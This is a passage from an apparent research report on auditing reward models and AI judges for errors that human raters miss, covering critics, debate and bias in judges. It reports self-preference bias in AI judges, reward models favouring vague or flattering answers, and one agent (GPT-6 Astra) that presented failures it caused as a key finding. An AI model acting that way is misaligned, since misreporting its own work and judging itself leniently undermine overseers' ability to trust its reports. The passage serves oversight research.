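A developer can also look at each rater's results across many pairs of this kind. A rater who chose at random on 20 pairs would have about a 96% chance of picking the sound version 6 to 14 times. Raters in the two groups would pick it 16 and 4 times on average. The developer also needs to break the results down by question, because raters may catch errors about famous events and favour errors that sound familiar.

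The reward model learns a margin of zero from the pooled votes both when half the raters know the facts and when nobody notices the error, but the remedy differs. In the first case, the developer can give the informed raters' votes more weight or show everyone the evidence. In the second, the developer has no better-informed votes to use.

### Testing the reward model on the same pairs

The developer can then have the reward model score both versions in every pair and count how often the sound version scores higher. The developer can also judge whether a margin is large by comparing it with the margins between two wordings of the same facts. If rewording alone typically changes the score by 0.5, a margin of 0.2 for the correct date is little evidence that the model can distinguish it from the wrong one.

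If raters notice the error but the reward model doesn't detect it, the training data may have contained too few errors of that kind, or the model may not be capable enough to detect them. The raters in the audit may also have been more careful than those who labelled the training data. More labels on such pairs or a more capable reward model could help.

In 2024, *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* reported such a case, in which reward models scored below 50% on pairs with subtle factual errors that native Korean speakers could easily spot. A year later, the best reward models tested on *RewardBench 2* did much better on factual errors in general.

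*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested people and four reward models on the same edited pairs. It used 100 pairs for each of five features and collected three human judgements per pair. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon, and generally favoured the vague or jargon-filled version more often than people did. On pairs that tested list formatting, they disagreed with people only about 15% of the time.

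To detect a blind spot, researchers have to compare the choices of people and reward models pair by pair, because overall rates can hide disagreement. Reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but they often made the opposite choice on a given pair. If people and a reward model each chose the flattering answer half the time, independently of one another, their rates would match but they would disagree on half of all pairs.

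The reward model can also prefer the sound version when raters do not. It starts from a language model that may already encode the date the Suez Canal opened, and it may have learned to penalise wrong dates from other pairs in which raters rejected them. It may also be responding to a trace of the editing, and a test with harmless edits would show this. If it is responding to the error itself, policy training could make that error less common even though the raters in the audit missed it. But further training on those raters' labels could weaken the preference, and a developer who judged the reward model only by its agreement with them would count its correct choices as mistakes.

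If neither raters nor the reward model can tell the two versions apart, accuracy on held-out human labels will not reveal the problem, because the raters who supplied those labels had the same blind spot.

### What an audit can miss

Raters may catch planted errors more or less often than natural ones. Reward models caught planted errors more easily in Malik and colleagues' tests. *Can We Trust the Judges?* cites a project that used only human-written errors because model-written ones were systematically different. Natural errors also come in combinations. *OptArgus* (2026), a paper on AI-written optimization models, notes that a single output may contain several interacting errors, with one mistake causing others. A wrong year might make a later calculation wrong too, giving a rater more chances to notice a problem. A developer can collect gold labels for a small random sample of ordinary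 outputs and compare the miss rates for natural and planted errors.

Every method that measures mistakes needs a better judge than the rater. A planted date can be checked against the source the developer used. For a subtle flaw in a long proof or a large program, there may be no person who can reliably supply the correct label, which is one reason developers have turned to AI systems as judges.

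An audit also tests only the differences that somebody thought to include. Raters could pass every test of dates, names and numbers and still overlook omissions. Experts can look for unfamiliar kinds of error by reading a random sample of outputs without a checklist, and the developer can then plant more errors of any kind they find. Wu describes how manual inspection revealed a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that had gone unnoticed for months after the dataset's release. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

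## Can AI critics and judges see what human raters miss?

An AI model can help catch problems that human raters miss, either as a critic or as a judge. A critic points out problems to a human rater, who still chooses between the outputs, so its mistakes affect the labels only if the rater accepts them. A judge replaces the rater, so its mistakes go straight into the labels.

A critic helps when it lets raters distinguish outputs that had looked the same to them. For the Suez pair, it could point out that the canal opened in 1869. Suppose again that 10% of raters notice the wrong date and 60% of the others choose the longer, wrong answer. The reward model then learns a margin of 0.16 in favour of the wrong answer. If the critic raises the share who notice to 70%, the correct answer gets 82% of the votes, and the reward model learns a margin of 1.52 in its favour.

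The rater also has to check the critic's claims. If the critic says a date is wrong, a rater who looks it up will accept the criticism only if it is true. A rater who agrees because the critic is usually right will accept it either way, so the labels will repeat the critic's mistakes. Those labels may still be better than the rater's unaided choices, but the developer could have got them from the critic alone.

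### Do raters do better than simply deferring?

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI guidance helps people find errors in an AI model's answers. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language.

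Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing it was usually but not always right. Half also received six questions, written by the same model, to guide their checking. Everyone revised their estimates, spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI, and gave a final verdict.

Participants with guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. A participant who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%. The model was right on 36 questions and wrong on 12, so a participant who corrected six of the wrong answers but rejected six of the right ones would still have scored 75%.

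Online research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants who found nothing against the answer often took that as a sign it was correct. They had some ability to detect errors, since their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But the guidance only made them doubt right answers more.

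The guidance itself was part of the problem. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought on average only 39% of the guiding questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A critic that named a specific error might have done better, and today's models are much stronger than GPT-4.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people discussed questions with GPT-3.5, and half of them also read a short AI-written argument for each answer. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone.

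Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot outperformed both people and the chatbot working alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the chatbot fewer messages, and those who sent none did best. They may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. This raises scores as long as people know things that the chatbot doesn't, but it can't correct the chatbot's mistakes on questions where people defer to it.

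### Debate, evidence and shared work

The null results come only from tests of simple forms of assistance. In a longer debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers over several rounds, so each can point out mistakes in the other's argument.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate and related methods on 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten little-known scientific and technological topics. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed.

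Participants' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate. In a comparison group, participants could question a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Their accuracy fell from 51% to 49%. The percentages are consistent with 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the comparison group, so the nine-point difference between the final scores could easily be due to chance. The debate group's 58% is also not clearly better than guessing, and some of the rise may have come from starting below 50%.

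Combining participants' judgements helped more. When the researchers pooled votes and weighted them by confidence, groups were right 65% of the time after the debate, up from 46% before it. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Participants who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall, so a developer could get more accurate labels by keeping only the confident ones.

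Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

The evidence is better for dividing the work between people and AI. Jain and colleagues had both check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI rater that searched the web was right on 87.7% of them, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater's repeated verdicts were least consistent, people were right 71% of the time and the AI rater 61%. Giving people those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

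Showing people the AI's search results and evidence, without its verdict, raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. That implies they judged about 85% of the difficult sentences correctly. The evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, which is consistent with people judging the evidence rather than just deferring. But the benefit disappeared as raters gained practice, and assistance that steered them towards a verdict became harmful. The gold labels also came from human raters, so even though those raters were careful, the labels may contain errors that people tend to miss.

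Contractors who used OpenAI's code critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone. People can struggle to correct an AI's mistakes even when their task is to check its work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Some of the AI's ratings contained planted errors, and the experts caught 44% of these errors while objecting to 10% of the correct ratings. They revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a wrong AI rating and 17% after seeing a correct one.

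### What do AI judges catch, and what sways them?

AI judges can catch errors that careful experts overlook, as GPT-5 did in Cecil and Freedman's study of medical answers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Only one reviewer, an AI, asked how a paper could report both "no passivation" and a protective coating. Another AI reviewer spotted a physiologically impossible heart rate, an error caused by writing some numbers in the wrong order. These examples don't show how often AI reviewers catch what people miss.

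AI judges can also be swayed by features unrelated to correctness. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests judges that handle both images and text, found that an answer's length biased them more than its position did. The judges also tended to score their own outputs higher.

An AI judge may prefer its own output because it is biased or because the output is better. To separate these explanations, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how each AI judge ranked its own medical answer with how other AI judges ranked the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the others did. Telling judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the author does not solve the problem.

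More capable models may not be fairer judges. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues of 20 models, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.

Confirmation bias affects AI judges too. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools to check an AI agent's work, then added a false note, attributed to an authority, about the result of an earlier check. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, even though the judge had collected decisive evidence. Many of the fifteen judges in Wu's study also changed their verdicts when told to reconsider.

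### Do a judge and a policy share blind spots?

If developers build the judge and the policy from related models, both may have learned the same mistakes, such as a wrong date. Suppose the policy answers 10% of questions incorrectly, and the judge knows the answers to 90% of all questions. If their gaps in knowledge are unrelated, the judge can catch about 90% of the policy's errors. If the gaps are the same, it will catch none, even though it still knows 90% of the answers.

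Research on related models has mostly measured which outputs AI judges prefer. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that the judge favoured the other model's outputs in nine of the 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges favoured models that behave like them, and other work linking self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge. A familiar style may therefore sway an AI judge much as fluent writing sways a person.

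A judge could notice an error in a related model's answer and still favour that answer, so a preference for related models doesn't prove a shared blind spot. To measure shared blind spots, researchers would have to compare how often a judge misses errors by related and unrelated models, using gold labels and errors of similar difficulty.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment at the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. The model then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A judge built from the same model might accept that interpretation, but the researchers did not test this.

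Panels of AI judges offer indirect evidence that variety helps. When Carro and colleagues had seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate, accuracy fell slightly, from 51% to 48%. In panels that mixed several companies' models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the difference may not be due to the models alone.

### Why agreement with raters is a poor test

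Developers usually validate an AI judge by measuring how often it agrees with human ratings. According to *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), existing evaluations collect those ratings as forced choices. When two outputs seem equal only because raters missed an error, the agreement rate can't reward a judge for detecting it.

Let $h$ be the share of raters who choose the correct answer and $j$ the chance that the judge chooses it. If the two choose independently, they agree with probability

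$$A = hj + (1-h)(1-j)$$

Each extra percentage point of judge accuracy changes $A$, the judge's agreement with human raters, by $2h-1$ points, where $h$ is the raters' accuracy. If raters guess at random, $h$ is one half and $A$ is 50% however accurate the judge is. If most raters choose the wrong answer, a more accurate judge agrees with them less.

For example, take 100 pairs, of which 80 are clear and 20 are false ties. On the clear pairs, 90% of raters choose the better output and the judge always does. The table compares three ways in which a judge might handle the false ties, where the wrong answer is the longer one:

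| On false ties, the judge | Correct on all pairs | Agreement, if raters toss a coin | Agreement, if 60% choose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| detects the error | 100% | 82% | 80% |
| guesses | 90% | 82% | 82% |
| picks the longer answer | 80% | 82% | 84% |

In the last column, the worst judge has the highest agreement with raters. If raters could declare ties, a judge that labeled every false tie a tie would agree with them more than a judge that detected the errors.

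When most raters choose the wrong answer, collecting more votes makes the label more consistent but less accurate. If 60% of raters are wrong, a single vote is correct 40% of the time, but the majority of five raters is correct only 32% of the time. A perfect judge would therefore agree with the majority on only 32% of those pairs.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows how much an AI judge's agreement with humans can depend on who the raters are. Three experts and five crowd workers had scored the same 1,600 news summaries. The AI judge's scores correlated on average at 0.55 with the experts' scores and 0.04 with the crowd workers'. Each crowd worker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other crowd workers' scores, so they were not answering at random.

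As the judge grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, its correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowd workers stayed close to zero. A developer who had only the crowd workers' scores would have seen almost no benefit from the larger judge. The experts had seen one another's scores before their final round, which may explain part of the difference. Narayanan does not claim that either group was right.

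Agreement rates can also make a judge look better than people. Suppose 60% of raters choose the longer answer and three raters vote on each pair. Two raters agree 52% of the time, but a judge that always picks the longer answer agrees with the majority 65% of the time. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that AI judges often appeared to match or surpass people when the researchers compared them with pooled human labels. With a matched human baseline and other controls, people did better overall on all three benchmarks.

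A developer can learn more by getting gold labels for the pairs where the judge and a rater disagree. In the last column of the table, the judge that detects every error disagrees with raters on 20 pairs and is right on all 20. The judge that picks the longer answer disagrees on 16 and is right on only eight. That judge also makes the same mistake as the raters on 12 other pairs, which the developer would find only by checking some of the pairs where they agree.
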